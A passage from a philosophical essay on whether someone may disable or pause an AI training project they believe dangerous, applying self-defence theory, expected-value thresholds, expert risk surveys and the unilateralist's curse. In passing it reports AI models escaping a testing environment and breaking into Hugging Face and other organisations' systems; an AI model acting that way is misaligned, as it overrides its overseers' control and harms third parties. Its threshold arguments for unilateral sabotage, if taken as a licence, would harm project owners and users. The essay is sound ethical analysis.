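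The dispute is then about whether to punish an attempt or a completed crime, and an attempt often carries a lighter sentence. Westen takes a reason for the lighter sentence from Plato's *Laws*. People who try and fail to do harm deserve as much punishment as people who succeed, but a community is rightly relieved when the harm doesn't happen, as Jack's neighbours are, and may express its relief through a lighter sentence.

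Steinhoff objects that one act can't be both a justified killing and an unjustified attempted murder. Westen answers that attempt is a crime of intention. It is complete once someone acts on an intention to do unjustified harm, and nothing that happens later can justify it.

This answers most of the objection about the lucky act, because nobody escapes punishment for malice. I don't think it shows that Fletcher is wrong, though. Relief at a windfall is a reason to be lenient, but we can feel it without thinking that the person who caused the windfall was justified. Robinson (2011) further argues, in *Objective Versus Subjective Justification*, that an objective rule also gives the correct results for people who resist or assist someone who is unknowingly justified. That at least makes the label "justified" matter beyond sentencing.

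### Can the view tell anyone what to do?

The main objection to the fact-relative view is that people can't follow it. A true alarm and a reasonable false alarm look identical to the person acting, but the view permits acting only on the true one. The philosopher Helen Frowe thinks this is enough reason to reject any such account of self-defence.

Steinhoff, in *Helen Frowe's "Practical Account of Self-Defence"*, replies that we follow objective instructions all the time. A recipe says "take three cups of flour", and it would be no more useful if it said "take three cups of what appears to be flour". You would do the same thing in either case. Likewise, someone who is convinced that they face a deadly attacker will act in the same way whether the rule mentions attackers or apparent attackers. (Steinhoff isn't a pure objectivist, since he also requires the defender to know that the conditions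 for self-defence are met.)

The reply works well for people who have made up their minds about whether the project is dangerous, but the actor in the AI case hasn't. The actor believes there is a 20% chance that the project will cause a catastrophe, so the instruction "disable it if it is dangerous" is of little use, because the actor can't tell whether the condition is met.

The philosopher Frank Jackson published the best-known example of this problem in 1991. A doctor has a patient with a minor but not trivial skin complaint and three drugs to choose from. Drug A will very probably relieve the condition but won't cure it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but the doctor can't tell which is which. Obviously the doctor should prescribe A. But the doctor also knows that A is not the best choice, because either B or C is better.

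In an AI version, two projects, Alder and Birch, are about to start training runs. One will cause a catastrophe that does 10,000 units of harm, and the other is harmless. Nobody knows which is which, and the evidence is evenly balanced. Pausing a project prevents any catastrophe it would have caused, but does 100 units of harm.

| What the actor does | Harm if Alder is dangerous | Harm if Birch is dangerous |
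|---|---|---|
| Pause Alder only | 100 | 10,100 |
| Pause Birch only | 10,100 | 100 |
| Pause both | 200 | 200 |
| Pause neither | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Pausing both projects is certain not to be the best option, because pausing only the dangerous one would be better. If the fact-relative view requires the best option, then pausing both is wrong, and the actor knows this in advance. Someone who cared only about avoiding wrongdoing would have to toss a coin and pause one project, since that has a 50% chance of being right. But nobody should do that, because it also has a 50% chance of allowing a catastrophe.

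In his first reply, in 2010, Graham agreed that the doctor should prescribe drug A but said that this "should" is pragmatic, not moral. Spelman finds this implausible, and it does seem strange to say that avoiding an even chance of killing a patient isn't a moral matter.

His later reply is better. Some wrongs are much worse than others, and a conscientious person will accept a minor wrong to avoid risking a grave one. Such a person would pause both projects, because pausing both does the harmless one a wrong of 100 units, while pausing only one runs a 50% risk of something vastly worse.

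Graham also denies that this abandons objectivism. He gives the example of a selfish person who becomes convinced that only pleasure and pain affect how well their life goes. This theory is about facts rather than evidence, but the person can still use it under uncertainty by working out how pleasant each possible outcome would be and applying a reasonable decision method to the results. Graham thinks we can use an objective moral theory in the same way. One might object that the decision method then provides part of the guidance. Graham replies that every moral theory needs some help from reasoning, since even a subjective one is useless to somebody who can't draw logical conclusions from it.

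I think this rebuts the charge that the view leaves people helpless, because a person who accepts objectivism can work out that they should pause both projects.

It works less well as a defence of the claim that pausing both is *wrong*. Graham says the dispute is about the kind of wrongness that ultimately concerns a conscientious person when they ask what it would be wrong to do. But in this case the conscientious person concludes that pausing both is wrong and, with Graham's approval, does it anyway, so they decided what to do on some basis other than whether the act was wrong.

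*What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* suggests that a conscientious person really cares about how good or bad the options are. It points out that you could avoid a lot of future wrongdoing by making yourself incompetent, because morality would then require very little of you, but no conscientious person would find that attractive.

Objectivists can still point out that the owners of whichever project was harmless lost 100 units because of a danger they had no part in. Those owners can reasonably feel wronged, even if they would have paused both projects themselves.

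## The view that reasonable belief justifies

An actor who pauses both Alder and Birch knows that one of the pauses is unnecessary. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman thinks this actor does what they ought to do. He once held the fact-relative view, but now thinks cases like this refute it.

In *Living with Uncertainty* (2008), Zimmerman begins with a conscientious person who asks "What ought I to do?" to avoid doing wrong. Such a person never deliberately does what they believe to be wrong, but they would pause both projects knowing that a better option exists. So "wrong" can't simply mean "worse than some other option".

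Graham answered that conscientious people will knowingly commit a minor wrong to avoid risking a grave one. The reviewer of Zimmerman's 2014 book *Ignorance and Moral Obligation* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews writes that an objectivist can consistently hold this view, but that it would still be very odd for a doctor to hand over the safe drug while thinking "I know this is wrong, but ..."

Zimmerman proposes instead that people ought to choose the option with the best prospects on their evidence. His first, rough formulation, "probably the best option", fails because it would rule out pausing both projects, which has no chance of being the best option. To estimate an option's prospects, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability on the evidence and adds up the results. Pausing both projects loses 200 units of value for certain, while pausing only one loses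 5,100 on average and pausing neither loses 10,000. Zimmerman calls the option with the best prospects the person's "best bet", and this calculation is a good first approximation to what he means.

The same method justifies the actor in the reasonable false alarm. Disabling the project is the better choice on the evidence, so the actor ought to do it and needs no excuse when the run turns out to have been harmless. Zimmerman accepts the parallel result for self-defence. According to the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Living with Uncertainty*, he thinks Brenda can be justified in killing Alf, who posed no threat to her, if all the evidence available to her indicated that his behaviour put her in grave danger.

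### Steinhoff's argument from necessity

Uwe Steinhoff also objects that the purely fact-relative view would forbid nearly all self-defence. Defensive force has to be the mildest that will work, and something milder is nearly always physically possible, whether or not anyone could have known about it. In his example, the defender could hit the attacker's bullet in mid-air.

Steinhoff (2020), in *The indispensable mental element of justification*, applies this to war. Suppose a dictator is about to invade. Someone could scare him into negotiating by telephoning to tell him where all his bunkers are, where he plans to go tomorrow and what he ate yesterday. Nobody on the other side knows these things, but on a purely fact-relative view that makes no difference. That view therefore implies that the war was unnecessary and unjustified, as is practically every other war.

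The dictator's enemies can pick up a telephone and say the right words, even though they don't know which words those are. So the principle that people are only obliged to do what they can do doesn't help here.

Westen tried to repair the theory by judging necessity by what was likely to work. Steinhoff replies that an omniscient observer has no use for probabilities, so they have no place in a theory based on the facts alone. This doesn't follow if some events are a matter of objective chance, because then the chances are among the facts. But Steinhoff's reply seems right about the telephone call, which the defenders miss because of ignorance, not chance.

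Steinhoff's own solution requires defenders to know that the conditions for self-defence hold, so those conditions must be ones a defender could know about. A "necessary" defence is then what a reasonable person in that situation would judge to be the mildest effective means. But Steinhoff still treats whether there is an attack as a question of fact. The defender's belief must be true as well as justified, and someone who violates a right because of a reasonable mistake has still violated it.

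So Steinhoff's argument weakens the purely fact-relative view without showing that reasonable belief is enough. Acting on even a true AI alarm would fail his test for self-defence if the actor put the risk at 20%, because such a person doesn't believe, let alone know, that the run will cause a catastrophe. He leaves room for a separate justification where the act is the lesser evil, and thinks that this too depends partly on the facts and partly on what the person was in a position to know. An actor with a 20% estimate would have to rely on this justification and argue that the relevant fact is a real risk, not a catastrophe that was actually going to happen.

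No one can guarantee that people will never misapply a standard. In his earlier criticism of Frowe, Steinhoff pointed out that unreasonable people may not know that they are unreasonable. The actor in the baseless false alarm can't tell that the belief is baseless and would call it perfectly reasonable. Requiring omniscience would be impractical, which is a good argument against it, but a practical standard can still be one that people sometimes get wrong.

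### The threshold

The calculation behind the example works for any act of this kind. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe if nobody intervenes, *e* the share of that risk that the act removes, *L* the loss if the catastrophe comes, and *C* the harm that the act does. Without the act, the expected loss is p × L. With it, the expected loss is p × (1 − e) × L, plus C. The act comes out ahead when

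p × e × L > C

so the threshold for *p* is C / (e × L). In the example this is 100 / (0.5 × 10,000), or 2%. An estimate of 20% passes, because the act takes 1,000 units off the expected loss at a price of 100. An estimate of 1% fails, because the act takes off only 50.

It follows that a mistaken estimate changes the verdict only if the mistake carries it across the threshold.

| Actor's estimate | What the evidence supports | Effect of the error |
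|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.5% | None, since both are above 2% |
| 20% | 3% | None, since both are above 2% |
| 20% | 1% | The actor disables a project they should have left alone |
| 0.5% | 5% | The actor leaves alone a project they should have disabled |
| 1% | 0.01% | None, since both are below 2% |

An actor can therefore misjudge the probability by a factor of nearly seven and still do the right thing, while mistaking 1.5% for 2.5% changes whether the act is right. Critics who show that an estimate was badly inflated must also show which side of the threshold the evidence was on before they can conclude that the act was wrong.

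Errors in the other three quantities matter just as much, because they move the threshold. Suppose a rival would start the same run a month later, so that disabling this project removes only 5% of the risk instead of 50%. The threshold rises to 20%, and at the actor's estimate, acting only breaks even. Raising the harm done by the act from 100 units to 1,000 would, on its own, have the same effect. An actor who has thought hard about *p* but hardly at all about *e* could easily get the wrong answer.

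The formula also compares the act only with doing nothing, whereas Zimmerman asks for the best of all the options. Suppose a warning to a regulator would remove 40% of the risk and do 5 units of harm. At a 20% risk, disabling the project is still better, with an expected gain of 900 units against 795 for the warning. At a 5% risk, the warning is better, with 195 units against 150 for disabling. Disabling removes a further 10% of the risk but does 95 more units of harm, so it is better than the warning only when the risk is above 9.5%, compared with a threshold of 2% when the only alternative is doing nothing.

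At the other extreme, a large enough loss lowers the threshold almost to zero. If the catastrophe would do ten billion units of harm, the threshold is one in 50 million, and almost any frightening story about AI might seem to justify wrecking something. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes, Zimmerman recognises that some prospects are so momentous that they outweigh everything else, however improbable they are. He also recognises that equal probabilities can rest on evidence of very different reliability, and he says that his formulation needs adjusting for both problems. Until someone makes these adjustments, the formula is much more trustworthy for a 20% risk based on test results than for a one-in-a-million risk based on an argument.

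### Limits that rights add

This test is one version of the view that reasonable belief justifies. It compares everyone's losses on a single scale, and many people who accept the view don't think right and wrong depend on such a comparison.

Kiesewetter (2018), in *What kind of perspectivism?*, agrees with Zimmerman that obligations depend on a person's evidence but objects to basing the whole view on values. He proposes instead that a fact can be a reason for or against an act only if it is part of the person's evidence. On his version, the fact that the users have done nothing to deserve it can count against disabling the project without anyone having to assign that fact a numerical value.

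Van der Vossen borrows Zimmerman's idea of a best bet but denies that expected value can capture it. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a man called Vince is liable to lethal force, and that this is enough to justify killing him. Suppose also that in a crowd of 100 people, 90 are certainly about to kill five innocent people and the other ten are innocent. Shooting one member of the crowd at random has the same expected value as shooting Vince, but van der Vossen thinks it is clearly not justified. In an AI equivalent, an actor knows that exactly one of five projects is deadly and disables one of them at random. The chance that the disabled project is the deadly one is 20%, as in the original case, but the choice seems harder to defend. It is not so easy to say why, because Vince, if he is innocent, could fairly object that the absence of a crowd does him no good.

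Under van der Vossen's own test, a person is liable if the defender is justified in believing that the person is about to violate someone's rights, or has culpably tried to. An actor who estimates a 20% chance of catastrophe isn't justified in believing that the developer is about to cause one, because the evidence favours the opposite. The developer might still be violating a different right, everyone's right not to be exposed to a 20% risk of catastrophe. Zimmerman believes that people have rights against some risks. If he is correct, the actor's case against the developer rests on the risk, which exists on the evidence even if the catastrophe would never have happened.

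This reasoning does not apply to the project's users, who expose nobody to danger. Harming them has to be justified as the lesser evil, which requires more than a net benefit, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. The formula can reflect this by requiring p × e × L to be greater than *k* × C, where *k* is the minimum ratio. If the minimum were five to one, the ratio of lives saved to lives lost in the trolley case, the threshold in the example would be 10%. If it were ten to one, the threshold would be 20%, and the actor's act would only just reach it. There is no agreed value for *k*, but any value above 1 means that some acts with a positive expected value are still wrong.

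### Whose evidence counts

Suppose the developer has test results showing that the planned run is harmless, but the actor has never seen them. The evidence supports a 20% chance of harm if only what the actor has read counts, and a nearly zero chance if the developer's files count too.

Zimmerman held in 2008 that the evidence *available* to the person counts, meaning evidence the person can and ought to use. He admitted that he could not say exactly what "can" and "ought" mean here, and his reviewer called this gap a serious drawback.

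Holly Smith (2011) pressed him further in *The "Prospective View" of Obligation*. In her example, as retold in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a doctor called Harry can do nothing or prescribe one of two drugs. Any of the three options might cure the patient. But the patient might lose a foot if Harry does nothing, his left hand if Harry prescribes the first drug, or his right hand, which would be worst of all, if Harry prescribes the second. Harry's evidence implies exact probabilities for these outcomes, but he has no time to work them out. A reliable colleague tells him only that, on those probabilities, doing nothing isn't the best bet.

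Zimmerman agreed that a conscientious Harry would do nothing anyway. He therefore no longer counts all of a person's evidence, only the evidence the person has taken into account. On this view, the beliefs and degrees of confidence that matter are those the person actually has and is justified in having.

Zimmerman's revised view has an awkward result in the AI case. Suppose the actor has read the test results but hasn't done the afternoon's arithmetic that would show they support a risk of only 1%. On this view, the 1% doesn't count until the actor does the arithmetic, and doing it changes their obligation rather than revealing that they ought to have left the project alone all along. The reviewer finds this hard to square with the fact that people often investigate to find out what they ought to do anyway. Zimmerman can reply that people are often obliged to investigate first, so the actor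 may still have done something wrong earlier by not doing the arithmetic.

Kiesewetter has a neater way of making the obtainable evidence count. On his view, when someone is deciding in advance about a later act, what they ought to do depends on the evidence they would have by then if they did everything they had decisive reason to do in the meantime. Suppose that on Monday the actor is thinking of disabling the project on Friday. A responsible person would telephone one of the project's engineers on Wednesday, and the engineer would share the reassuring results. Then it is already true on Monday that the actor ought to leave the project alone on Friday, although they don't yet have the evidence that makes it true. If the actor never telephones, what they ought to do on Friday depends only on what they know by then, and their mistake was not telephoning on Wednesday.

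That matches how people usually criticise a hasty act ("you should have asked"). It also limits how much checking is required, since nobody has decisive reason to spend a year investigating a danger that may arrive within days. But it makes justification depend heavily on how the developer would have responded. If the engineer would have refused to talk, the results don't bear on whether the act was justified.

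Counting everything the developer knows would bring back much of the fact-relative view, since the actor could then do wrong because of a file they had no way to find. But leaving the developer's knowledge out lets people manipulate the verdict by hiding evidence. Van der Vossen imagines a group of killers who hide their crimes by threatening the families of anyone who might report them. Since nobody has evidence against the killers, his theory implies that they are not liable to defensive force. Similarly, a developer that hid its alarming results could remain protected from an actor who would otherwise have been justified in stopping the run.

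Van der Vossen accepts this, arguing that people can gain rights through wrongdoing in other ways. In his example, Beth's will leaves everything to Chuck, who murders her and gains a right to her money. The example is not well chosen, because many legal systems bar murderers from inheriting from their victims so that they can't profit from the crime. This suggests that a developer shouldn't benefit from hiding evidence. But that rule concerns fairness to the actor afterwards. It gives the actor no reason to act beforehand, since they don't know there is anything to find.

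A rival company could also forge test results that make a harmless project look dangerous and leak them to the actor. If the forgery were convincing enough, disabling the project would be the actor's best choice given the evidence, and only the forger would do wrong.

### The innocent target's complaint

The owners of the harmless project can call this absurd, because it makes their protection against having their work wrecked depend on what a stranger has read, when it should depend on what they have done. Van der Vossen admits that the implication is worrying and says he used to think it was clearly wrong.

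He now accepts it because of an argument about the homeowner and the murderer's innocent twin. Given her evidence, the homeowner may shoot, so in shooting she isn't doing anything she ought not to do. It is then hard to see how she wrongs the twin or breaches a duty she owes him. But each duty owed to a person corresponds to a right that person holds, so if she breaches no duty to the twin, she violates no right of his. He must therefore have lost his right against her, through no fault of his own.

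The first step rests on a variant of the drug case. Vince is about to set off a bomb that will kill at least a hundred innocent people. Annie can stop him with a method that is certain to kill him and five of the innocents. Or she can gamble on one of two other methods. One will kill only Vince and the other will kill Vince and 95 innocents, but she can't tell which is which. Obviously she should not gamble. The five who die have reason to regret her choice, but van der Vossen thinks they couldn't reasonably have demanded that she gamble with everybody else's lives.

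A weakness here is that van der Vossen describes the five as *not* liable, so by his own account Annie may kill people who still have their rights if enough is at stake. He can say that the doorstep case is different because there is no larger group to save, and only the twin's apparent attack could justify shooting him. He may be right, but the users of an AI project are in the position of the five, not the twin, so the actor can be justified in harming them even if they have lost no right. *Against the Evidence-Relative View of Liability to Defensive Harm* goes further and also rejects his conclusion about the doorstep case.

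He also replies that innocent people lose only some of their protection. The twin is liable to the homeowner, who has the misleading evidence, but not to a neighbour who knows who he really is. If most people judge correctly most of the time, there will usually be someone who is permitted to protect an innocent person.

Zimmerman accepts that rights depend on other people's evidence and applies this view to criminal trials. He holds that if prosecutors acting in good faith make a compelling case against an innocent defendant, the defendant has no right to an acquittal. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls this conclusion bracing but not implausible. Zimmerman softens it by adding that the defendant doesn't deserve the punishment, because desert depends on the facts.

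In the reviewer's next examples, the implications of Zimmerman's revised view are harder to accept. Suppose the defence has demolished the prosecution's case, but the jury convicts because of an unconscious racial bias. The defendant plainly had a right to an acquittal. On Zimmerman's view, however, whether he had that right depends on which option had the best prospects given the jurors' beliefs, excluding the irrational ones. Or suppose you borrow a book, promise to return it, and then forget about it. The owner still has a right to the book, but on this view your duty to return it depends on beliefs that you may no longer have. A version of the view that counts all the evidence a person has would handle the jury example better. These examples are stronger objections to Zimmerman's choice of evidence than to the general idea that evidence matters.

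One could also reply that innocent people already put up with much reasonable risk. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jonathan Quong argues that everyone benefits from letting people drive carefully, so nobody has a right that careful drivers stay off the road, even when one of them loses control. He doesn't extend this to the homeowner, because she treats the twin as if he lacked a right that he has.

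The users of the AI project are in one respect more like pedestrians. If the catastrophe would hit everyone, the actor is trying to protect them too, and on the evidence they might well gain from the act. The developer's owners have less reason to be reassured by this, because they bear much more of the 100 units than other people do and gain no more from the safety.

### Dividing the question

Several writers try to satisfy both the actor and the target by using each standard to answer a different question. In *Justification Under Uncertainty*, Segev (2012) uses the facts to answer his ideal question and justified belief to answer the practical one.

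He argues that the facts still matter because a standard based on belief alone would be circular. A nurse who wonders what she ought to do is trying to form a belief about something other than just her own beliefs. But he also thinks that the practical answer is complete in its own right. According to Levenbook's review in Jotwell, he holds that people who had good grounds for believing that they were following a correct moral standard can have a justification, not merely an excuse, so it should count against criminal liability. He also thinks that self-defence law goes wrong when it mixes the two standards, which puts him at odds with Steinhoff, whose test for self-defence mixes them. Levenbook is not convinced that mixing them is a mistake, because there may be good policy reasons for it.

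Zimmerman objects to splitting "ought" into several senses. In his example, a doctor, Jill, asks you which of three drugs she ought to prescribe. The first is in fact best, she believes the second is, and her evidence favours the third. Telling her that she *objectively* ought to prescribe the first, *subjectively* the second and *prospectively* the third doesn't help, because she wants to know which one to give the patient, and the answer can only be one of them.

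This is a strong objection to someone who only offers Jill the list. It is less of a problem for Segev, because Jill is asking the practical question and he gives that question a single answer, based on what she is justified in believing. Segev and Zimmerman would give the actor with the well-founded 20% estimate the same advice beforehand, but they would disagree afterwards if the run turned out to have been harmless. Segev can say that the ideal answer was to leave the project alone, while Zimmerman thinks the only answer was to disable it.

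Frowe instead holds that a defender's reasonable beliefs determine whether he may use force, while the facts determine whether the target is liable. The homeowner may therefore shoot the twin, even though the twin has not lost his right not to be shot.

Van der Vossen thinks this is close to incoherent. If the twin has a right that the homeowner not shoot him, she has a duty not to shoot him, so she can't also be permitted to. The contradiction disappears if duties of this kind can sometimes be overridden, as the engineer's duty to the workman is in the trolley case. But the homeowner saves nobody, unlike the engineer, who saves five people. To treat the cases alike, Frowe would have to say that the good the homeowner *reasonably expected* to do overrides the twin's right. This is hard to accept in the homeowner's case, where one innocent life is at stake on each side, but easier in the AI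 case, where the actor expected to reduce other people's losses by 1,000 units while causing a loss of 100.

Van der Vossen also objects that the proposal makes the twin no safer, since the homeowner may shoot him whether or not he keeps his right. That is true, but keeping the right can still matter afterwards, because it supports a claim to compensation. Compensation cannot help the twin if he is killed, but it could be worth a good deal to the owners of a harmless project who have lost most of the 100 units.

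## When belief in an AI emergency is reasonable

In *The Moral Grounds of Reasonably Mistaken Self-Defense*, the philosopher Renée Jorgensen Bolinger (2020) describes two women who each use a taser on a man who wasn't going to hurt them. In the first case, *Stalker*, Dahlia is walking home alone at night. Alex follows her, stops when she stops, and rushes at her when she turns down an alley. He only wants to scare her, but she tases him. In the second, *Testimony*, an extraordinarily reliable source mistakenly tells a dignitary that a man called Alishan is a skilled assassin who plans to kill her. Her only chance would be to disable him before he attacks, so she tases him when he comes over to shake hands.

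Both women are sincere and follow their evidence. The dignitary may even have the better evidence. But most people think she seriously wronged Alishan, while Alex has no complaint against Dahlia. Bolinger concludes that the dignitary's mistake was rational but not reasonable, because a reasonable mistake requires more than a belief supported by the evidence.

This is awkward for the actor in the reasonable false alarm, whose main defence is that the evidence supported the 20% estimate, because the dignitary could also appeal to the evidence.

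### Which signs people may act on

Bolinger's explanation is about fairness. Strangers can't read each other's intentions, so everyone runs a risk of being attacked and a risk of being mistaken for an attacker. If people decide for themselves when to use force, those who care least about hurting the innocent are the safest, because they hesitate least, and mistaken force falls mostly on groups that others find suspicious.

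A shared rule can spread these risks more fairly by settling which behaviour people may treat as a sign of attack, such as pointing a weapon at someone. Under the rule that Bolinger proposes, a mistaken defender wrongs nobody if:

- the other person did something that conventionally signals an attack;
- everyone knows that it counts as a signal, and people can normally avoid doing it without undue cost;
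- the defender made a reasonable effort to get better evidence and has none that undermines the signal;
- the force would have been permissible if the threat had been real.

Alex could easily have avoided following Dahlia, but Alishan did nothing to cause the false report and couldn't have foreseen it. In another case, a woman is withdrawing cash on a rainy night in an area where the statistics link muggings to black men. A black man hurries into the lobby and reaches for his wallet, and she tases him. Even if the statistics are accurate, she wrongs him, because he could avoid looking threatening only by staying away from cash machines, and nobody can fairly demand that.

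Bolinger draws on both sides of the main dispute, assuming that rights are fact-relative but concluding that some mistaken defenders act permissibly and aren't merely excused. Their permission comes from a fair social practice and not from good evidence alone.

### Is anything a signal of AI danger?

An outsider's evidence about an AI project is mostly like the dignitary's. It consists of forecasts, leaked files and warnings from people who claim to know, and the developer may have had no part in producing it.

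A developer breaking a public agreement would be a better signal. If all the major developers agreed to stop training any model that passed a certain test for dangerous abilities, and one of them carried on regardless, everyone would know what that meant, and the developer could have avoided it. But there is no such agreement about what counts as too dangerous. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes asking American and Chinese experts what the risks are and how to address them, and predicts that a survey held now would produce many contradictory answers and no clear majority. Even if the experts agreed, they would probably want a regulator to enforce the limit, not any stranger who noticed a breach.

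Training a powerful model can't be the signal either, because an AI company can't stay in business without doing it. Some critics will answer that building such models already violates everyone's rights, so the company isn't entitled to stay in that business. They may be right, but then their case depends on that claim about rights and doesn't need a signal.

The account has a deeper problem with new dangers. In the signalling model Bolinger uses, a behaviour remains a signal only if it accompanies real threats often enough. No AI has yet caused a catastrophe, so nobody has been able to learn which behaviour comes before one. A rule that allowed self-defence only in response to established signals would forbid it against the first danger of any new kind, however good the evidence was.

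In an earlier paper about racial bias in self-defence, *Reasonable Mistakes and Regulative Norms* (2017), Bolinger argues that if no evidence-based rule can be made fair, the only just alternative is a rule that permits no mistakes. By the same reasoning, the mistaken AI actor would currently wrong the developer, though perhaps blamelessly.

The actor can still argue that disabling the project was the lesser evil, even if the developer signalled nothing. That argument needs a well-founded estimate, and in late 2026 an actor could have cited quite a lot of evidence for one.

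### What the experts estimate

In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that progress in AI will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question did not specify a time frame. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the same question to 241 AI models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. An actor who consulted ten chatbots would probably conclude that everyone roughly agrees. Kauk suspects that the models' answers reflect published surveys and other human writing, in which case the ten answers aren't independent.

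More recent human forecasts come from an expert panel that answered between 19 May and 10 June 2026, as described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The question was about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts answered for a world where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and for one where it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Their median answers were:

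| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Median estimates don't show how much people disagree. In an earlier forecasting tournament, domain experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) estimated the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Excluding a few answers of exactly zero, the middle 90% of estimates ranged from one in a million or less to 37%.

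Some of the more alarming figures need careful reading. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports how 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) described a one-in-five chance, within five years, of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing mass harm that could kill millions. But the study also counted financial losses above $100 billion as catastrophic, even if nobody died. The study's experts also disagreed about which risks were most concerning. When they each picked their top three, the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of the lists.

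Estimates of the risk also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard audience whose median estimate before the event was in the 40–60% range. AI researchers gave a median of 5% on a similar question, but the Harvard audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk. An actor whose friends all work on AI safety hears from a similarly selected group.

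None of these figures is about a particular training run. The panel put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 1% if progress is rapid. If developers carry out 50 large runs in that time and the risk is spread evenly, each run carries a 0.02% risk, a hundredth of the 2% threshold in the example. The risk surely isn't spread evenly, but someone who thinks one run carries a 20% risk needs evidence about that run.

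### Warnings from developers, and the incidents of 2026

Some of the people building these systems have given much higher estimates. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites estimates of about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Williams's figure assumes no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

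In July 2026, OpenAI announced that two of its models had escaped from an internal testing environment and reached the internet, where they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that the company paused parts of its development work. Hendrix's *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (2026) mentions that AI agents from Anthropic and Meta also broke into other organisations' systems.

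One might suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger, since a frightening product sounds like a powerful one. Klonick's *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026) argues that the real lesson of the Hugging Face breach is how self-serving hype steers regulators towards the wrong fixes. But Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, as saying that the fear inside the companies "is not a marketing stunt". Coxon said that senior people, if anything, tone it down for the press.

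The incidents are better evidence than the warnings because they show what particular systems did. They give an actor some reason to worry that a similar model could get out of its test environment. But escaping from a test environment falls far short of causing a catastrophe, and a developer that pauses in response has given some evidence that it will stop when things go wrong.

Treating a developer's own warning as the missing signal, and so as a licence to disable the project, would be a terrible rule. Developers would stop giving warnings, and everyone else would lose some of the best information they have about the danger. The warning is better than the dignitary's tip in one respect, because it comes from the developer, who could have kept quiet. It is as if Alishan himself had told people that he might be an assassin. But Bolinger's rule requires that people can avoid the signal without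 undue burden, and developers could avoid this one only by keeping quiet about a deadly risk, which nobody should want them to do.

### When experts differ by orders of magnitude

Some of the disagreement arises because people are estimating different things. One person may be estimating the chance of extinction, and another the chance that a tenth of humanity dies, which is much more likely. Their estimates may also cover different periods, such as a decade or a century, and a forecast made on the assumption of no regulation isn't a forecast of what will happen. An actor should check for these differences before comparing any numbers.

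Suppose that three experts have studied the same run and answer the same question with estimates of 0.01%, 1% and 30%. The average estimate is just over 10%, far above the 2% threshold, but the median is 1%, which is below it. Whether to disable the project then depends on which one we use.

A good argument for using the average is that it gives the correct probability if each expert is equally likely to be right. Ord and colleagues apply the same reasoning to arguments that might be unsound. But the average depends almost entirely on the third expert's estimate. If the actor gave that expert only 5% of the weight and divided the rest equally between the other two, the result would still be about 2%. Somebody could therefore lose their project because of one person whom the actor thinks is almost certainly wrong.

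The median has the opposite fault, since it would stay at 1% even if the third expert said 99% and had seen test results that the others hadn't. No formula can replace finding out why the experts disagree. But an actor can choose a method before seeing the numbers and stick to it even when the result is reassuring.

Different acts also need different amounts of confidence. In the earlier example, warning a regulator removes 40% of the risk and does 5 units of harm, so its threshold is 0.125%. At the median estimate of 1%, the actor should leave the project running but certainly send the warning. Expert disagreement rarely justifies doing nothing, since some action would usually be worthwhile even if the less worried experts were right.

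### Ten people with the same worry

The discussion so far has assumed a single actor. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg consider a group of well-meaning people, any of whom can take a step that affects everyone. Each person estimates the step's value, with some random error, and takes it if the estimate is positive. If the step is harmful, most of them will probably see that. But the harm is done if even one person overestimates the step's value by enough, and this becomes more likely as the group grows.

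Suppose that ten people independently assess a harmless AI project, and that each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous and disabling it. The chance that none of them disables it is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one does is about 40%. With 50 people, that chance rises to about 92%.

To bring the chance of a false alarm from the group of ten back down to 5%, each person's chance would have to be about 0.5%. That is a demanding standard, because it is about a tenth of the chance allowed for someone acting alone.

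The same point holds if you are the one who is alarmed. If someone else will disable the project anyway, your doing so changes nothing. Your decision matters only if everyone else holds back, so you should decide as if they have, and consider what you can infer from their restraint.

Suppose your own estimate of the risk is 20%. Each of the other assessors would have a 50% chance of raising the alarm if the project were dangerous and a 5% chance if it were harmless. Each one who stays quiet is then evidence that the project is harmless, because an assessor is nearly twice as likely to stay quiet about a harmless project (95%) as about a dangerous one (50%). The middle column of this table is calculated with Bayes' rule. The last column assumes that half of the people alarmed would do nothing about it, out of fear or scruple.

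| Others who assessed the project and held back | Your revised estimate, if everyone alarmed would act | Your revised estimate, if only half of them would |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 12% | 16% |
| 4 | 1.9% | 8.0% |
| 9 | 0.08% | 2.3% |

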